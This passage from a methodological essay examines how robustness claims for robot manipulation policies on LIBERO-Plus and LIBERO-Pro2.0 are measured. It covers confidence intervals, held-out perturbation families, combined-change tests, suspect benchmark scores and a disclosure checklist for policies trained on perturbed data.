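or 2.3 points. To measure the difference between two policies to within a margin $m$, each needs about $2p(1-p)(1.96/m)^2$ rollouts, where $p$ is the success rate. Near 50%, that means 192 rollouts each for a margin of 10 points and 768 for a margin of 5.

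These margins apply to further scenes of the same kind. For a claim about new families, each family counts as one observation, and LIBERO-Plus has only seven. The gains of OpenVLA-OFT+ over OpenVLA-OFT_m in the seven families average 10.8 points, with a standard deviation of 12.1. For seven observations, the 95% interval is

$$10.8 \pm 2.45 \times \frac{12.1}{\sqrt{7}}$$

or roughly −0.4 to 21.9 points.

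This calculation treats the seven families as a random sample of the changes a robot might encounter, but Fei and colleagues chose them to cover the policy's inputs. It also assumes that the gains roughly follow a bell curve, but the 37.2-point camera gain is far above the rest. Without the camera family, the interval runs from 2.7 to 10.0 points. Removing the best result makes the evidence look stronger, so the formula evidently suits these gains poorly. A cruder test considers only whether each family's result is a gain or a loss. If the two were equally likely, all seven results would go the same way one time in 64. The training therefore probably helps with families like these, but the size of the average gain is very uncertain.

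A more basic problem is that only the starting-pose family was wholly held out of training, and one family is too few to calculate a margin of error across families. Holding out each family in turn, and training a new policy each time, would give a held-out gain for every family, although the gains wouldn't be fully independent because the policies would share much of their training data.

The table shows how the margin depends on the claim.

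| What the claim covers | One observation is | Number in LIBERO-Plus | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More starting-pose scenes in the same tasks | A rollout | 1,550 | 2.3 points |
| New starting poses in other tasks | An original LIBERO task | 40 | About 5 points |
| New families | A family | 7 | 11.2 points on the average gain |
| The same training with another seed | A training run | 1 | Unknown |

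The second row assumes a correlation of 0.1 between rollouts of the same task. With about 39 rollouts per task, that multiplies the variance by 4.8.

Adding families narrows the interval far more than adding rollouts does. If gains vary between families as much as they do here, 10,000 rollouts per policy would give a margin of error of about 11 points when spread over seven families and about 5 points when spread over 25.

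*LIBERO-Pro2.0* shows the benefit of a longer list of changes. If each of its 42 changes counts as one observation, OpenVLA-OFT+ scores an average of 0.3 points below OpenVLA-OFT_m, with an interval from −1.6 to 1.1. That interval is too narrow, because some changes appear in two versions and all of them use the same eight tasks. But even an interval twice as wide would exclude an average gain of 5 points on changes like these.

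### Changes that nobody listed

No benchmark, however large, can include every family of problems a robot might meet in use. A record of past failures is a better guide to what the tests miss. A warehouse could sort its last 60 robot failures by cause. If every cause belonged to a tested family, the share of failures with untested causes would probably be below 5%, because finding no cases among $n$ observations gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$. The estimate stops being useful if the robot moves to a different building, or if staff record only the failures they recognise.

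Trials on a real robot can catch problems that a simulator leaves out, but they are usually too few to confirm a modest gain. Li and colleagues tested two policies on a real robot with distractors, new backgrounds and different lighting. The policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 77 of 120 trials, and the one trained with their method, DRIVE, succeeded in 88 of 120. The difference of 9.2 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 12, so chance could explain it.

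A larger gain is easier to distinguish from chance. *X-World* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy built on a video-generation model on six real tasks, with 20 trials each. The policy succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for X-VLA. If X-VLA also had 120 trials, the margin of error on this 23.4-point difference is about 11 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

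### Testing two changes at once

The easiest held-out test to build combines changes that the policy was trained on separately. Seven families of changes give 21 possible pairs, and none requires adding new objects or textures to the simulator. The test suits policies trained on LIBERO-Plus data better than those trained under domain randomization, whose training already includes combinations.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of the six perturbation families other than language, with 2,000 rollouts per pair. The table compares some of the results with the success rates expected if the two changes in each pair acted independently, given a 97.1% success rate in ordinary scenes.

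| Pair | First change alone (%) | Second change alone (%) | Expected together (%) | Measured together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Background and noise | 85.8 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Lighting and camera | 82.1 | 57.3 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Camera and noise | 57.3 | 71.5 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Lighting and starting pose | 82.1 | 39.1 | 33.1 | 29.7 |

Across all 15 pairs, measured success is 3.4 to 12.9 points below the expected rate, and 6.6 points below on average. Fei and colleagues found the shortfall statistically significant for 12 of the pairs. Changing the background lowered this policy's success rate by 11 points when nothing else had changed, and by almost 20 when the camera had already been moved. Testing each change separately therefore overestimates how well a robot will perform when it faces several at once.

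The same test on OpenVLA-OFT+ would show how well training on single changes prepares a policy for combinations. If that policy succeeds in about 97% of ordinary scenes and the effects of camera and noise changes are independent, it should succeed in about 85% of scenes with both. A score near 85% would be good evidence that the two improvements hold when the changes are combined. A score of 60% would still beat OpenVLA-OFT, but would mean much of the improvement depends on the changes appearing one at a time.

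### Were the combined tasks still solvable?

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on 20 combinations of two or three changes and concluded that robustness to single changes doesn't reliably carry over to combinations. Some of the scores are hard to explain with that conclusion. For two of the policies, the table compares success under the hardest change in a combination with success under the whole combination.

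| Combination | OpenVLA-OFT, hardest change alone (%) | OpenVLA-OFT, combined (%) | π0.5, hardest change alone (%) | π0.5, combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter opening and new object colour | 69.6 | 12.5 | 70.0 | 12.5 |
| Tighter opening and mistimed gripper | 69.6 | 12.5 | 70.0 | 12.1 |
| Dropped object and restated instruction | 18.3 | 0.0 | 65.3 | 17.5 |
| Blocked destination and displaced joints | 17.6 | 60.0 | 19.8 | 73.8 |
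| Similar distractor, new table texture and moving camera | 38.3 | 81.3 | 16.3 | 31.7 |

The benchmark has eight evaluation tasks, so a policy that always solved one task and never solved the other seven would score 12.5%. OpenVLA-OFT scored exactly 12.5% in three combinations. The third combined the mistimed gripper with a new table texture. All five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% in those three combinations. The published averages don't show which tasks each policy solved.

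Only these three combinations include the tighter opening. Recolouring an object lowers OpenVLA-OFT's score by only about 3 points on its own. It seems unlikely that recolouring would lower it by 57 points once the opening is tighter, and that four other policies would collapse similarly. More likely, something in the combined scenes made most of the tasks impossible, or much harder than the team intended. Two of the scores are 12.9%, which matches 31 successes in 240 rollouts. Each task supplies only 30 rollouts, so at least two tasks must have been solvable in those combinations.

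The last two rows of the table have the opposite problem. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 38.3% of rollouts when the camera moves, but in 81.3% when the table also has a new texture and a similar-looking object stands nearby. Extra difficulties shouldn't more than double the success rate, so the single and combined tests almost certainly used different settings. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of combining changes.

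The team describes six rounds of human review for its single-change scenes but none for the combinations. A person could check the three suspicious combinations by steering the simulated arm through the eight tasks in each, which would take only 24 successful attempts. Until someone does, the pairs from Fei and colleagues are better evidence that combined changes are harder than the single-change scores suggest.

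### Separating scores by training data

When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), they told researchers not to train on its 15 test corruptions and supplied four others for choosing settings. Robot benchmarks could similarly set aside one or two perturbation families for development.

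LIBERO-Plus has no such rule, so research groups have adopted their own conventions:

- Wei and colleagues divide their results table into policies tested zero-shot and policies trained on LIBERO-Plus data.
- Gu and colleagues leave OpenVLA-OFT+ out of their table because it trained on LIBERO-Plus data, and say so in the caption.
- Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, describe their own LIBERO-Plus test as zero-shot.

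The divided table is the best of these because it shows both groups without ranking them together. The separation matters more now that zero-shot scores have caught up. X-World reaches 76.5%, while Libra-VLA and ABot-M0 match OpenVLA-OFT+ at about 80%. Readers can therefore no longer tell from a high total whether a policy trained on the benchmark's perturbations.

"Zero-shot" also covers very different kinds of preparation. Libra-VLA skipped large-scale pretraining on robot data, while X-World was pretrained for ten days on 64 H100 GPUs, first on robot and human videos and then on robot actions. Yang and colleagues pretrained one of their image encoders on about 73 million frames from 62 robot datasets. They also corrupted some training images to help the policy cope with out-of-date views. None of this preparation used LIBERO-Plus data, but the image corruption could help with the benchmark's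 noise family.

A single label for the whole policy is therefore too coarse. A more useful report would mark each perturbation family as trained, similar to something trained, or absent from training as far as the developer knows. It could then fairly compare OpenVLA-OFT+ with zero-shot policies on new starting poses, because OpenVLA-OFT+ had no perturbed training data for that family. It succeeds in 30.3% of those tasks, while X-World succeeds in 72.5%. When the camera moves, OpenVLA-OFT+ succeeds in 92.8% and X-World in about 53%, but only OpenVLA-OFT+ was trained on data with moved cameras.

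Groups should also publish a result for every test task. People make small errors when they copy percentages from paper to paper. Gu and colleagues, for example, list UniVLA's total as 43.9%, while the original figure is 42.9%. Papers also disagree on the make-up of the test. Fei and colleagues count 312 layout tasks in the Spatial suite and 385 in Long, while Li and colleagues give the reverse. A file listing each task and its outcome would resolve both problems and let others compare two policies task by task, which usually gives a smaller margin of error than comparing their averages.

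### A disclosure list, filled in

The left column below lists what a report should disclose about a policy trained on perturbed data. The right column gives the published information for OpenVLA-OFT+.

| Item | OpenVLA-OFT+ |
|---|---|
| Claim | More robust to a wide range of unseen variations |
| Pretraining | More than 970,000 robot trajectories |
| Perturbed training data | Over 20,000 trajectories according to the paper, 14,347 in the public files |
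| Kinds of change in training | Camera, lighting, background, noise, language, added distractors |
| Kinds of change held out | New starting poses, moved targets |
| Distance from training to test | 5° for camera angles, no training ranges published for lighting or noise |
| Training runs | One reported, 100,000 steps |
| Control with ordinary demonstrations | Not reported |
| Test size | 10,030 tasks, one rollout each |
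| Average gain on the five fully trained families | 12.9 points over OpenVLA-OFT_m, 14.0 over OpenVLA-OFT |
| Gain on held-out starting poses | 8.6 points over OpenVLA-OFT_m, −1.6 over OpenVLA-OFT |
| Gain on held-out moved targets | Not reported separately |
| Ordinary scenes | 92.1% on the eight tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, compared with 92.5% for OpenVLA-OFT_m |
| Combined changes | Not reported |
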